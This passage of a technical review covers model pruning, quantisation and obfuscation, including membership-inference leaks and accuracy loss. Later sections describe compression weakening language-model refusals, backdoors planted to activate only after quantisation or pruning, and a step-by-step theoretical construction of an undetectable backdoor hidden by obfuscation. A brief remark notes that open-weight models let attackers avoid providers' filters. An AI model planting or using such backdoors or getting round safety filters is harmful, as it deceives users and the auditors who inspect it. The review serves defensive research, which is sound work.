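The attack works because models tend to be more accurate and more confident on records they have already seen. The simplest version guesses that a record was in the training data whenever the model classifies it correctly. Suppose half the records the attacker tests were in the training data. If the model's accuracy is A on training records and B on new ones, the attacker is right with probability

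½A + ½(1 − B) = ½ + ½(A − B)

If a model scores 98% on its training data and 80% on new data, an attacker can guess correctly whether a record was in the training data 59% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. The difference between the two scores measures overfitting, the extent to which a model has learned its training examples instead of a general rule. Better attacks also use the model's confidence, which can differ between training records and new ones even when the model classifies both correctly.

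Pruning could reduce how much a network memorises its training data, because fewer weights leave less room to store it. But developers usually retrain a pruned network on the same data, which could increase memorisation again.

### Opposite findings on pruning

*Against Membership Inference Attack* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2020) proposed pruning as a defence. MIA-Pruning prunes the network to a range of sparsities, trains an attack model against each pruned network, and keeps the sparsity at which the attack does worst. The table gives percentages before and after pruning.

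| Network and data | Test accuracy | Attack accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| LeNet-5, handwritten digits | 99.3 → 99.4 | 67.0 → 53.4 |
| VGG16, CIFAR10 | 91.3 → 91.4 | 62.0 → 59.0 |
| MobileNetV2, CIFAR10 | 90.1 → 86.1 | 62.8 → 59.0 |
| VGG16, CIFAR100 | 64.8 → 66.9 | 67.6 → 58.6 |
| MobileNetV2, CIFAR100 | 64.1 → 57.7 | 66.2 → 62.7 |
| ResNet-18, CIFAR100 | 73.5 → 74.1 | 69.9 → 63.5 |
| MobileNetV2, ImageNet | 71.9 → 68.8 | 66.9 → 64.8 |
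| ResNet-18, ImageNet | 69.8 → 69.3 | 66.2 → 61.3 |

The attack became less accurate on all eight, although it still did better than guessing. MobileNetV2, a network already designed to be small, lost three to six points of test accuracy, while the others lost little or nothing. The largest drop in attack accuracy, on LeNet-5, deserves some caution because the attack's 67% accuracy before pruning is surprisingly high for a network with so little overfitting. LeNet-5 classified 99.3% of new digits correctly, so the simplest attack could have been right at most 50.4% of the time.

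Yuan and Zhang (2022), in *Membership Inference Attacks and Defenses in Neural Network Pruning*, reached the opposite conclusion. They produced 255 pruned networks from seven datasets, using four pruning methods and removing 50% to 90% of the weights. They then retrained each network on its original training data. Their attack, SAMIA, uses the model's confidence, the correct label, and how much the output changes when the attacker adds a little random noise to the input.

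SAMIA's attacker trains and prunes five similar networks, called shadow models, on data the attacker controls. Because the attacker knows which records were in that data, the attacker can use the shadow models to learn how a pruned network responds to records it was trained on and records it wasn't.

Pruned networks usually leaked more than the original when they were about as accurate. Removing scattered weights was among the worst methods for privacy, while removing the filters with the smallest total weight leaked least. The attacker did not need to know how the developer had pruned the network. When the attacker chose the pruning method and sparsity at random, the attack lost less than 7% of its accuracy in ten of 12 combinations of network and data, and 12% and 27% in the other two.

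The main comparison was not entirely fair, because Yuan and Zhang attacked the pruned networks with SAMIA and the originals with a simpler attack that used only confidence. Some of the apparent increase may therefore come from the better attack. They also ran each experiment only once. But they also measured the difference in average confidence between training records and new ones, which does not depend on the choice of attack, and in most settings it grew after pruning.

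### What retraining does to the leak

In *Towards Privacy Aware Deep Learning for Embedded Systems*, Duddu, Boutet and Shejwalkar (2020) measured the effects of pruning and retraining separately, using the same confidence attack throughout. They tested networks trained on pictures of clothing, shopping records and location records. Pruning alone reduced both the leak and the networks' accuracy. Retraining restored the accuracy but raised the leak above that of the unpruned network. The leak fell again only with very heavy pruning, which also reduced accuracy.

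Duddu and colleagues explain that retraining forces fewer weights to store the same information. This fits Yuan and Zhang's results well, but it can't fully explain the disagreement, because Wang and colleagues also trained their networks as they pruned them.

Two other differences probably matter. Wang and colleagues chose the sparsity that helped the attacker least, while Yuan and Zhang reported results across a fixed range. Yuan and Zhang also limited overfitting in their unpruned networks by stopping training early and penalising large weights. Wang and colleagues compared MIA-Pruning with ordinary training without a privacy defence, and their unpruned VGG16 classified 99.66% of its CIFAR10 training images correctly. Pruning may help a badly overfitted network but harm one whose developer has already limited overfitting, though neither study tested this directly.

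A developer who prunes a model in the usual way, retrains it and checks only its accuracy should therefore not expect better privacy.

### Quantised models and membership inference

Duddu and colleagues also binarised the weights and activations of three CIFAR10 classifiers. The table compares the measured attack accuracy with the accuracy the formula above gives from overfitting alone. All figures are percentages.

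| Network | Test accuracy | Attack predicted from overfitting | Attack measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| NiN, full precision | 86.2 | 56.0 | 56.7 |
| NiN, binarised | 78.7 | 51.6 | 51.8 |
| AlexNet, full precision | 80.3 | 58.8 | 60.4 |
| AlexNet, binarised | 66.8 | 50.9 | 51.4 |
| VGG, full precision | 89.0 | 55.3 | 58.7 |
| VGG, binarised | 74.6 | 52.5 | 52.7 |

The predictions are close, especially for the binarised networks. Binarisation seems to protect the training data mostly because the network learns it less well, which also lowers test accuracy by 7 to 14 points. When the researchers trained the binarised networks to imitate a more accurate full-precision one, much of the accuracy and part of the leak returned. The binarised VGG network reached 86.5% accuracy, and the attack on it rose to 54.5%.

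Average attack accuracy can hide serious leaks. An attack that identifies a few training records with near certainty and guesses about the rest scores only slightly above 50%. In *Bits for Privacy*, Zhang, Qu and colleagues (2025) therefore measured how many training records an attacker could identify while mistaking only one in a thousand new records for training data. They used the Likelihood Ratio Attack (LiRA), which trains 64 shadow models, half with the record in question and half without it, then checks which half the target model's behaviour resembles more.

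One study quantised the weights of trained image classifiers but not the activations. On CIFAR100, the LiRA attack identified 37.65% of the training pictures from the full-precision network, while wrongly flagging about one in 1,000 new pictures. Across the study, 4-bit networks leaked about as much about their training data as full-precision ones. With AdaRound, one of three rounding methods tested, LiRA still identified 21.96% of the training pictures from the 2-bit CIFAR100 network.

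The leak almost vanished at 1.58 bits, the average needed to store a weight that can take only three values (log₂ 3 ≈ 1.58). LiRA then identified 0.31% of the CIFAR100 training images, but test accuracy fell from 70.2% to 62.4%. On a harder dataset with 200 classes, AdaRound at 1.58 bits reduced accuracy from 58% to 33%. Another rounding method, BRECQ, preserved more accuracy on CIFAR100, but over 100 runs its networks fell into two groups, one of which leaked much more than the other, so a developer who checked only one run could easily misjudge the leak.

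The 1.58-bit result may also overstate the protection. In their comparison of network designs, Zhang and colleagues describe quantising the target model but not the shadow models. An attacker who quantised the shadow models too would have had a better guide to how a 1.58-bit network behaves on its training data.

*Revisiting Privacy Risks in Quantized Deep Neural Networks* (Fu, Li and Wang, 2026) made a broader comparison of eight attacks and six quantisation methods, rounding activations as well as weights. At 8 bits, quantisation had virtually no effect on the leak. At 4 bits, the effect depended on the method and the network. The SAMIA attack was right 87.1% of the time against a full-precision ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR100. Five of the six 4-bit versions lowered this only slightly, to between 81.7% and 86.3%, while the sixth lowered it to 69.3%.

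The clear exception was MobileNetV2 on another collection of photographs, where most attacks on the 4-bit versions did little better than guessing. Fu and colleagues found that 4-bit rounding had made this network almost equally uncertain about training pictures and new ones, whereas ResNet-18's uncertainty still differed considerably between the two. They conclude that changes in the outputs fully explain the effect on privacy, but a close study of two networks is limited evidence for such a strong claim.

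At 2 bits, most attacks failed, but several of the networks had become too inaccurate to use. Two quantisation methods left ResNet-18 with about 1% accuracy on its own training images, no better than guessing at random among the 100 classes. Zhang and colleagues had obtained usable 2-bit networks, one of which lost less than half a percentage point of accuracy on CIFAR100. Their networks most likely stayed accurate because they rounded only the weights. Bit width alone is therefore a poor guide to accuracy or privacy.

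All these experiments test particular attacks, and a better attack could extract more. In *An Indicator of Membership Inference Security in Post-Training Quantized Models*, Aubinais, Formont and colleagues (2025) looked for a way to measure security against the most powerful attack possible, even if nobody has invented it yet. Calculating that security directly appears to be extremely hard, so they derived an indicator that developers can estimate from data.

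Shipping a compressed model can also give an attacker a second source of evidence. Fu and colleagues describe CompLeak, a 2026 study by Li, Gao and colleagues that combines the outputs of a full-precision model and its compressed version to infer whether a record was in the training data. An attacker can query both versions when a company runs the full model on its server and puts the compressed one in its app.

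Fu and colleagues' results also suggest how much obfuscation could help if it hid a model's internals perfectly. Two of their eight attacks used gradients from inside the network, and the other six used only its outputs. On full-precision networks, the best attack with gradients was right 80.8% of the time for location records, compared with 74.3% for the best attack without them. The figures were 78.9% and 72.9% for hospital records, and 89.0% and 87.1% for CIFAR100 pictures.

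## What the methods cost in accuracy and reliability

Han, Mao and Dally's *Deep Compression* (2016) combined pruning, quantisation and a compact file encoding to shrink an image classifier from 240 to 6.9 megabytes without losing accuracy. A year earlier, Chen and colleagues found that HashedNets usually made fewer errors than ordinary networks that stored the same number of values. Compression can therefore leave accuracy almost unchanged, but only up to a point that depends on the model, the method and the task. A developer who compresses harder to disguise a model may well pass that point and lose accuracy.

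### Fewer bits per weight

In *Quantization Degradation in Large Language Models* (2026), Zhou, Cao and colleagues quantised the weights of ten language models and tested the models on common sense, knowledge and reasoning. They report retention, the share of the original model's advantage over random guessing that the quantised model keeps. Random guessing averages 25% on a test with four choices per question, so if a model scores 85% and its quantised version scores 70%, retention is (70 − 25)/(85 − 25) = 75%.

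The table shows average retention, in percent, for Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 14 billion weights, quantised with GPTQ. This method rounds a few weights at a time and adjusts the rest to compensate.

| Bits per weight | 0.6B | 1.7B | 4B | 8B | 14B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 100.7 | 100.8 | 100.1 | 100.2 | 100.1 |
| 4 | 70.8 | 80.7 | 95.4 | 95.9 | 98.1 |
| 3 | 30.6 | 44.2 | 72.4 | 81.2 | 87.9 |
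| 2 | 6.3 | 3.6 | 2.5 | 2.2 | 8.4 |

Quantising the models to 8 bits caused no measurable loss of accuracy. At 4 bits, the three larger models lost less than 5%, while the smallest lost nearly 30%. At 2 bits, every model did little better than guessing.

The rounding method matters as much as the number of bits per weight. At 3 bits, an 8-billion-weight Qwen3 model retained 38% of its performance with simple rounding to the nearest value and 91% with SpQR, which keeps the most sensitive weights at higher precision.

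Image models lose accuracy in a similar way. In *GLF-Q*, Sun, Liang and colleagues (2026) used ImageNet photographs to compare methods that round both weights and activations. ViT-B, a vision transformer (an image model built much like a language model), classified 84.5% of the photographs correctly at full precision. With an older method, RepQ-ViT, it scored 68.5% at 4 bits and 0.1% at 3 bits, no better than guessing among 1,000 classes. With GLF-Q it scored 83.2% at 4 bits and 78.2% at 3 bits. Retraining a model with the rounding in place can make even fewer bits workable. *StableQAT* lists results for a small vision transformer retrained this way, whose accuracy fell from 73.8% to 72.6% at 4 bits, 68.2% at 3 bits and 54.5% at 2 bits.

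Accuracy does not always fall as the number of bits falls. In *Automating Clinical Information Retrieval from Finnish Electronic Health Records* (2026), Llama-3.1-70B answered 95.3% of questions correctly at 16 bits, 65.1% at 8 bits and 92.1% at 4 bits, so the 8-bit scheme evidently suited the model badly. *Which Quantization Should I Use?* (2026) found that two 5-bit versions of Llama-3.1-8B scored slightly higher on average than the original, though the difference is probably noise.

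### Why the loss is small at first and then steep

Removing one bit roughly doubles the rounding step and the resulting error in the model's scores. Suppose the right answer outscores the best wrong one by 1, and rounding adds a random, normally distributed error to that gap. The model changes its answer only if the error pushes the gap below zero. The table assumes the error has a standard deviation of 0.4 at 4 bits.

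| Bits | Typical error | One-step question still right | Ten-step problem still right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.025 | 100% | 100% |
| 5 | 0.2 | 100% | 100% |
| 4 | 0.4 | 99.4% | 94% |
| 3 | 0.8 | 89% | 33% |
| 2 | 1.6 | 73% | 5% |

Between 8 and 5 bits, the error grows eightfold without lowering accuracy, because it is still much smaller than the gap. Between 4 and 3 bits, the error doubles and accuracy falls by ten points. In the last column, which assumes the model must get ten independent steps right, the same doubling lowers accuracy by 61 points. Real questions have gaps of many sizes, so real accuracy curves bend less sharply.

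At low bit widths, removing even half a bit per weight can sharply reduce accuracy. In *Any-Rate* (2026), which stores weights at fractional bit widths, Qwen2.5-3B solved 24.6% of the problems in GSM8K, a set of school maths questions, at 2.5 bits and 3.9% at 2 bits.

Depth also makes the curve steeper. Zhou and colleagues describe how error builds up from layer to layer as

Rₗ₊₁ ≈ GₗRₗ + Qₗ

where Rₗ is the squared error reaching layer l, relative to the size of the correct values, Qₗ is the error that the layer's own rounding adds, and Gₗ is the factor by which the layer amplifies what it receives. With Q = 0.01 and 30 layers, the final error is 0.30 if every layer passes errors on unchanged (G = 1). If every layer amplifies them by a tenth (G = 1.1), it is 1.64, larger than the signal. The smaller Qwen3 models amplified errors through a run of middle layers, while the larger ones mostly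 passed them on or damped them slightly, which helps to explain why size protects a model at 3 and 4 bits.

Pruning gives the same shape of curve because it removes the least important weights first. In the twelve-weight toy layer from the section on pruning, removing the six smallest weights removes 3% of the sum of the squared weights. Removing three more raises the share removed to 31%, and another two raises it to 71%.

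### Removing more weights

In *Reasoning Models Can be Accurately Pruned Via Chain-of-Thought Reconstruction*, Lucas, Behdin and colleagues (2025) pruned reasoning models, which write out long working before they answer, without retraining them. They mostly used SparseGPT, which runs sample text through the model and chooses the weights to remove so that each layer's output changes as little as possible. The table shows the percentage of the 500 maths problems in MATH-500 that two Qwen3 models solved with each choice of sample text.

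| Weights removed | 8B, web pages | 8B, maths with its own solutions | 14B, web pages | 14B, maths with its own solutions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 96.2 | 96.2 | 97.2 | 97.2 |
| 30% | 94.8 | 97.2 | 95.0 | 97.0 |
| 40% | 90.6 | 96.8 | 95.8 | 97.0 |
| 50% | 56.4 | 86.2 | 83.0 | 96.2 |

At 50% sparsity, changing only the sample text raised the 8B model's score by 30 points. The same text gave 94.0% with ALPS, another pruning algorithm. The steep part of the curve therefore depends partly on how the developer prunes.

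Retraining can allow more weights to be pruned. In *Hidden in Plain Sight*, Jang, Lee and colleagues (2026) removed weights gradually while they continued training the model, and they describe the results as strong up to 99% sparsity. They mainly measured perplexity, which reflects how well a model predicts ordinary text. The table shows Qwen3-8B-Base's scores on actual tasks, in percent.

| Weights removed | Average of seven multiple-choice tests | GSM8K |
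|---|---|---|
| None | 65.1 | 87.6 |
| 70% | 57.8 | 28.1 |
| 90% | 44.8 | 2.4 |
| 95% | 41.6 | 2.9 |
| 99% | 39.0 | 2.1 |

Random guessing on the seven tests would average about 36%, so the sparsest model had kept very little of its ability. Jang and colleagues point out that mathematical reasoning collapses much earlier than perplexity suggests. In their example, a worker earns $10 an hour for 40 hours and 1.2 times that rate for five hours of overtime. The model with 70% of its weights removed correctly calculated the $12 overtime rate, but then added only $12 to the $400 of regular pay, instead of $60 for the five hours.

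*Sparse but Not Simpler* (Zhang, 2026) pruned and retrained DeiT-III, a vision transformer. The model's ImageNet accuracy stayed within a few points of the original at 70% sparsity but fell by about twenty points at 90%.

### Fewer hash slots

Many of the measurements for feature hashing now come from recommendation systems, because they have to store data about every item and user. Airbnb's *JourneyFormer* (2026) hashes about 10 million listings into a table of 16 million slots. If one hash function maps M items to N slots, the probability that a given item shares its slot with at least one other is about 1 − e^(−M/N).

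| Slots for 10 million items | Items that share a slot |
|---|---|
| 100 million | 10% |
| 16 million | 46% |
| 10 million | 63% |
| 5 million | 86% |
| 1 million | over 99.9% |

*JourneyFormer* gives a lower collision rate for its own table, 25.6%, because its formula in effect leaves out one item from each shared slot. Airbnb also looks up every listing with six hash functions, so two listings rarely share all their slots. A larger table would cost more to train and run, so the company chose a table size of 16 million as a compromise.

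As collisions increase, accuracy falls much more slowly than the table might suggest. Weinberger and colleagues' spam filter worked well with ten words per slot. *Probabilistic Hash Embeddings for Online Learning of Categorical Features* (2025) found that fewer slots made a model's results less stable but performance declined slowly. *Balanced Co-Clustering of Users and Items for Embedding Table Compression* (2026), however, argues that hashing makes accuracy hard to maintain because it takes little account of the data.

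Hash collisions probably reduce accuracy mostly for rare items. If one listing appears 990 times in the training data and another in the same slot appears 10 times, 99% of what the model learns for that slot comes from the first. The rare listing therefore gets a value that mostly describes the common one, and average accuracy barely changes.

### What an average hides

Quantisation harms multi-step reasoning more than most tests show. Lian, Krichene and colleagues (2026), in *Quantization Inflates Reasoning*, quantised Qwen3-4B with AWQ, which takes account of activations when rounding the weights. At 3 bits, the model's average score fell from 63.7% to 60.3% on general tests and from 72.5% to 45.7% on reasoning tests. It also wrote nearly four times as much reasoning per answer. At 4 bits it was as accurate as the original and wrote only 8% more, but longer reasoning can cancel the gain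 in speed. One set of reasoning problems took 292 seconds with a 4-bit version and 285 seconds at full precision.

A pruned model may never finish its answer. *To Reason but Not to Stop* (2026) retested a small DeepSeek-R1 model after pruning, using problems it had previously solved. With 60% of its weights removed, the model never stopped reasoning on 72% of the harder MATH-500 problems and on all the programming problems. *Improving the Chain-of-Thought Compressibility of Pruned Reasoning Models via Long--Short Contrastive Pruning* (2026) found that a pruned model lost 3.1 points on MATH-500 but 14.0 on AIME, which is harder.

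The usual checks can miss a loss in reasoning accuracy. According to *ThinkBit* (2026), perplexity and multiple-choice scores barely distinguish 2-bit models whose reasoning accuracy differs by more than ten points.

Quantisation can also reduce accuracy on long inputs. *Does quantization affect models' performance on long-context tasks?* (2025) tested five models on inputs of more than 64,000 tokens and on tasks with long answers. The 8-bit versions lost about 0.8% on average, while 4-bit versions lost up to 59% on some tasks. The losses tended to be worse in languages other than English. They also varied between models. One 4-bit format barely affected Qwen-2.5 72B on a task where Llama-3.1 70B lost 32%.

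In classifiers, the accuracy loss can be concentrated in a few classes. If a class makes up 1% of the test images, its accuracy can fall from 90% to zero while overall accuracy drops by 0.9 points. *Input-Layer Starvation* (2026) describes work by Hooker and colleagues in which pruned image classifiers kept their overall accuracy, but most of the loss fell on rare classes and unusual examples. *Understanding the Impact of Model Pruning on Long-Tail Forgetting and Explanation Reliability* (2026) found a similar pattern in medical images, where rarer conditions, which may be the ones a doctor most needs to catch, generally lost accuracy earlier and lost more of it.

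Some of this damage is avoidable. *Input-Layer Starvation* studied small network-intrusion detectors and traced most of their uneven losses to pruning each layer separately, which left the first layer with too few connections. Zhang found a more general cause in DeiT-III, which was that pruning removed weights from the parts of the network that each class relied on. Restoring those weights for a class reversed most of the damage to it, while restoring the same number elsewhere reversed far less.

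### Whether compressed models still refuse

Compression can make a language model less likely to refuse harmful requests, as it was trained to do, even when the model keeps its ordinary abilities. *Quality Is Not a Safety Proxy Under Quantization* (Kadadekar, 2026) compared 45 compressed versions of six models with less compressed baselines. In nine of the 45 versions, the refusal rate fell by 12 to 68 percentage points while a measure of text quality rose or dropped by less than two points. Seven of those nine used 4-bit quantisation with GPTQ or AWQ.

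The number of bits cannot fully explain the changes in refusals. By an AI judge's count, GPTQ changed the refusal rate by as much as 51 points, while a 4-bit version in GGUF, a popular format for running models on home computers, changed it by at most 2.7. The models tested had no more than about 7 billion weights, so refusals may change less in larger ones.

Other studies find that quantisation has no consistent effect on refusals. *Is 4-Bit Quantization More Than Noise to a Chat Model's Safety Behaviour?* (2026) cites six audits that together show refusals rising in some models and falling in others. *Silent Alarm* (2026) notes that quantisation sometimes strengthens refusal, although it considers weaker safety the general rule. The 4-bit Qwen3-4B that Agnihotri and colleagues tested showed weaker safety.

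A model's refusal rate can hold steady or rise after quantisation even though the model answers some harmful requests it used to refuse. *Alignment Collapse Under KV Cache Quantization* (2026) quantised the values that a model stores about earlier text, instead of its weights. LLaMA-3.1-8B refused 65.3% of 320 harmful requests before quantisation and 76.6% at 3 bits. At 3 bits it answered about 25 (12%) of the requests it had originally refused, and refused about 60 that it had originally answered. At 2 bits its refusal rate fell to 34.7%.

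The margin argument may explain which refusals fail. *Is 4-Bit Quantization More Than Noise to a Chat Model's Safety Behaviour?* cites a finding that the refusals that were weakest in the full-precision model fail first. Looking inside the model is not much help, because Kadadekar found that the direction in the activations that researchers associate with refusal had hardly moved in any quantised version, including those that had largely stopped refusing.

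Huang and colleagues argue that pruning weights makes harmful and ordinary requests look more alike inside the model, so jailbreaks become easier. In *Pruning Unsafe Tickets* (2026), however, pruning designed to discourage unsafe answers raised the refusal rate on one test from 55.7% to 93.2%. Both can be true because a developer who prunes to save space does not choose which weights to remove with safety in mind.

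### Harm that appears only after compression

Compression can also activate behaviour that an attacker has planted. In *Exploiting LLM Quantization* (2024), Egashira and colleagues showed that an attacker can publish a language model that behaves well at full precision but harmfully once a user quantises it. This works because rounding turns many full-precision models into the same quantised one. In the earlier 8-bit example, every weight between 0.33 and 0.35 became 145, so an attacker can adjust weights within such ranges without changing the quantised model.

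The first study covered simpler rounding methods. *Mind the Gap* (2025) extended the attack to GGUF, which chooses its rounding by optimisation, and succeeded with three models and nine GGUF data types. *Adversarial Contrastive Learning for LLM Quantization Attacks* (2026) developed it further for one 8-bit and two 4-bit formats. *Fewer Weights, More Problems* (2025) demonstrated a version for pruning, in which the harmful behaviour appears only after the user removes weights.

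An auditor who examines only the published full-precision model will not see the problem. One precaution is to test the exact compressed file and settings that will be used. These tests can still miss behaviour that nobody thought to look for, so it also matters who made the model.

Kadadekar proposes a quick first check for accidental damage that looks for changes in how a model words its refusals. It flagged all nine of the dangerous versions and one borderline case, and cleared 23 of the 45. But Kadadekar had tuned the check on those same versions, and it might not detect a planted behaviour unrelated to refusals. *Q-realign* (2026) proposes restoring a model's safety training as part of quantisation.

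### Can a defender find a useful setting?

The evidence suggests that few, if any, settings disrupt attacks while leaving the model useful. At 8 bits, most models keep their accuracy, but the best attacks work about as well as before. Extreme sparsity stopped adversarial examples from transferring to the original network, and 1.58-bit weights nearly eliminated one leak of training data, but both settings reduced accuracy considerably.

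Better compression methods may not help against attacks, since they seem to preserve accuracy by preserving the original computation. When Zhou and colleagues compared pairs of quantised models, the one that retained more performance also had internal values closer to the original's in 98% of the pairs that differed only in number of bits, and in 87% to 89% of those that differed only in method. They did not test attacks, but by the margin argument a model with internal values close to the original's should share most of the original's weaknesses.

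Heavy pruning does not make a model's decisions much harder to trace either. For each of 100 kinds of image, Zhang looked for a small set of network parts that could reproduce DeiT-III's decisions. These sets averaged 15.0% of the parts in the original network and 0.6 to 0.8 percentage points more in four pruned versions, even though two of those versions had lost 90% of their weights and about twenty points of accuracy.

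## When obscurity is worth adding, and what protects a model better

Compression hides a model poorly, but purpose-built tools such as ModelObfuscator can stop existing attack programs while slowing the model by only about 1%. Defenders of these tools can argue that undoing the obfuscation takes more effort than most attackers will make, without having to claim that it is impossible.

### The case for delay

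Obfuscation "is not security" but is "a great cost multiplier", according to *Defeating AI assisted reverse engineering or at least trying to*, a 2026 report from Quarkslab, which sells protection software. A developer may replace a model every year, so obfuscation that holds for ten months protects it for most of its useful life. Many would-be attackers can run a free tool but can't reverse-engineer a library, and they will probably give up when the tool fails. If the developer can also change a secret faster than attackers can recover it, each recovered secret will already be out of date. This use of obfuscation is consistent with Kerckhoffs's principle, provided the developer doesn't rely on obfuscation alone.

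Suppose, purely for illustration, that 100 people might attack an app's model. Ninety would gain $200 each and ten would gain $10,000 each. Preparing an attack takes $50 worth of work on a plain model file and $2,000 on a disguised one. People attack only if they expect to gain more than they spend. Each attacker costs the developer $1,000, spread over the year the model is in use, and the disguise costs $15,000. If someone publishes a recovered copy, the 90 people with less to gain start attacking too.

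| Situation | Losses from attacks | Cost of disguise | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| No disguise | $100,000 | $0 | $100,000 |
| Disguise lasts all year | $10,000 | $15,000 | $25,000 |
| Someone publishes a copy after six months | $55,000 | $15,000 | $70,000 |
| Someone publishes a copy after one month | $92,500 | $15,000 | $107,500 |

Obfuscation saves money if it lasts longer than two months. Some obfuscation lasts much longer. Google was hashing the feature names in Chrome's phishing filter by 2011, and Liang and colleagues reported recovering them in 2016.

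### One recovery serves every copy

Whether obscurity is worth adding depends mostly on how soon one skilled attacker shares the results. DLModelExplorer took at most 20 minutes per model to undo ModelObfuscator's obfuscation, so the cost to an attacker who has such a tool is far below $2,000.

A developer could give every user a differently disguised copy, or change the disguise every month. An attacker would then have to repeat some of the work to extract the model again, but would have little reason to, because the copies all give the same outputs and an adversarial example prepared on one works on the rest. To make an extracted copy useless, the developer has to change the model itself, and even then some adversarial examples will probably transfer to the new version.

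### AI agents and the price of recovery

The 90 casual attackers in the example would also return if the work became easy enough, even with nothing published. AI agents are making reverse engineering much easier. Mandel, Grimmelmann and colleagues (2026) argue in *Cheap Reverse Engineering and What It Will Do* that the law can no longer rely on the difficulty of reverse engineering to separate permissible study from impermissible copying. According to InfoQ's *Reverse Engineer Anything Project Brings AI Agents to Binary Analysis* (2026), the open-source tool Reverse Engineer Anything, which connects coding agents to professional analysis software, had more than 200,000 stars on GitHub by October 2026. Zorz (2026), in *AI reverse engineering let researchers add a new feature to Slack*, describes how the security firm Intezer used AI to rebuild source code for Slack and Apple's Finder from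 the shipped programs and their makers' documentation.

*Humans vs. Machines* (Doria, De Rosa and colleagues, 2026) tested nine language models on two small compiled programs that 48 people had analysed in an earlier study. GPT-5.5 Pro, Claude Opus 4.8 and Kimi K3 understood the programs about as well as the ten best people. They took about 11 minutes on average, compared with 47 minutes for those people on one program and 75 on the other.

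Obfuscation still made a difference in April 2026, when Elastic Security Labs' *The Cost of Understanding* tested whether Claude Opus 4.6 could recover a password from 19 obfuscated versions of a small program. It succeeded on seven, at a cost of $0.47 to $6.00 each. Using the strongest settings on six of those seven did not stop it, although one became 4.5 times as expensive to solve. It failed on all seven versions that combined the most layers of obfuscation. Elastic made these versions with Tigress, which slowed compiled models at least 194-fold in tests by Zhong and colleagues, so such heavy protection is hardly practical for a neural network on a phone.

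Newer models are much better at this. *The Next Challenge for Agentic Cybersecurity* (Zhang, 2026) introduced SRE-Bench, a set of 262 compiled programs protected against analysis, and found in August that the best of five models, GPT-5.6 Sol, fully solved 31.5% of them. By October, OpenAI was reporting 88.0% for GPT-6 Astra on a single attempt, according to *Frontier AI can now reverse-engineer software binaries* (Popular AI, 2026). OpenAI's figure for GPT-5.6 Sol was 55.9%, so its results are not comparable with Zhang's. But on OpenAI's measure, success still rose by 32 percentage points from GPT-5.6 Sol to GPT-6 Astra.

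Defenders can point to *Reveree* (Benkraouda, Cai and colleagues, 2026), which tested nine models on 88 reverse-engineering challenges. On the hard ones, the models usually found a program's structure but failed to understand its logic, and few failed attempts succeeded with a larger budget. Quarkslab likewise never saw an agent undo a protection. Its agents instead ran the relevant pieces of the program and read the results, or sometimes invented an answer.

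These experiments used ordinary programs, not obfuscated neural networks. But DLModelExplorer also gets a model's weights by running the code and reading the results, which requires little understanding of the obfuscation. Quarkslab recommends that a protected program return a plausible wrong answer when it detects analysis. This would work less well for a model, because an attacker can compare the answers with those from an untouched phone.

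AI companies have started to obstruct such work. KIberblick's *Coding-Agenten bremsen Reverse Engineering aus* (2026) reports that Anthropic's Claude Code passes requests flagged as cybersecurity work to an older model, and that OpenAI has blocked some accounts. The older model is Claude Opus 4.8, one of the three that matched the best people in the test by Doria and colleagues. Kimi K3, another of the three, has downloadable weights, so an attacker can run it without a company's filter.

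### Backdoors that an auditor cannot find

Obfuscation also hinders people with good reasons to inspect a model. Researchers began their independent studies of SafetyCore and Chrome's phishing filter by extracting a model, and stronger obfuscation would have made those studies harder.

In the worst case, obfuscation could hide a deliberate flaw. In *Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models*, Kalavasis, Karbasi and colleagues imagine a bank that hires a consultancy to build a model for approving loans. The consultancy secretly wants to sell approvals to applicants, who would only have to change minor details in their records. It proceeds as follows:

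1. It trains an honest model and converts it into a circuit of simple logical operations.
2. It chooses a secret number, runs it through a pseudorandom generator (a function whose outputs look random), and stores the output in the circuit.
3. It adds a rule that approves the loan if the least significant digits of the application contain a number that the generator turns into the stored one. The digits must also contain a valid digital signature, so someone who sees one doctored application can't make others.
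4. It obfuscates the circuit and converts it back into a neural network.

The fourth step uses a cryptographic method called indistinguishability obfuscation. It guarantees that if two circuits have the same size and give the same output for every input, nobody can efficiently tell their obfuscated versions apart.

The proof compares the backdoored circuit with one whose stored number is truly random. If the secret has 128 bits and the stored number has 256, the chance that some secret produces a random stored number is at most 1 in 2¹²⁸. The rule in the random-number circuit would therefore almost certainly never apply, so that circuit would behave exactly like the honest one, and obfuscation makes the two indistinguishable. The generator's outputs look random, so nobody can efficiently distinguish the backdoored circuit from the random-number circuit either. The bank therefore can't find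 the backdoor, even if it can inspect every weight.

Kalavasis and colleagues describe their construction as purely theoretical and leave open whether practical disguises could hide a backdoor in the same way. As a precaution, the bank could inspect the model before obfuscation and then run the obfuscator itself. The consultancy would then lose the protection the proof gives it, though a backdoor in an ordinary network can still be difficult to find.

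### Watermarks that a thief can disrupt

Obfuscation can also hurt owners, because a thief can use it. Some owners hide a message, called a watermark, in a model's weights so they can later prove that a copy is theirs. In one scheme, the owner averages the weights of a chosen layer into a list of numbers, multiplies the list by a secret table, and reads the message from the result. The owner can read the message this way only if the layer still has the expected size and order.

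Yan, Pan and colleagues (2023), in *Rethinking White-Box Watermarks on Deep Learning Models under Neural Structural Obfuscation*, defeated nine white-box watermarking schemes by adding dummy units that do not change the model's outputs. For example, a thief can add two units that take the same inputs with the same weights, then give their outputs weights of +5 and −5 so that they cancel. The thief can also replace a unit whose output has a weight of 3 with two identical units whose outputs have weights of 1 and 2. After the thief rescales and shuffles the units, the dummies are hard to pick out.

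The attack reduced the watermark checks to chance. It needed no training data, retraining or knowledge of the watermark, and it did not affect the model's accuracy. ModelObfuscator protects an owner's model in much the same way, by adding decoy layers. Yan and colleagues also found a way to remove the dummy neurons and recover the watermark, but it requires the original watermarked model. Owners will usually have kept that model, so the attack makes proving ownership harder but not necessarily impossible.

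### What the alternatives hide, and from whom

| Measure | What it hides | From whom | What an attacker can still use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disguise on the device | Layout, names and stored weights | People with unadapted tools | Weights in memory, outputs |
| Model on a server | Structure and weights | Users | Outputs |
| Whole model in trusted hardware | Weights and intermediate values | The device's owner | Outputs, possibly side channels |
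| Scrambled weights outside trusted hardware | Exact weights | The device's owner | Structure, patterns in the scrambled weights, outputs |
| Encrypted computation | Data, the model, or both | Whoever runs the calculation | Outputs, for those allowed to see them |
| Cryptographic obfuscation | How the program reaches its answers | Anyone who holds the program | Outputs |

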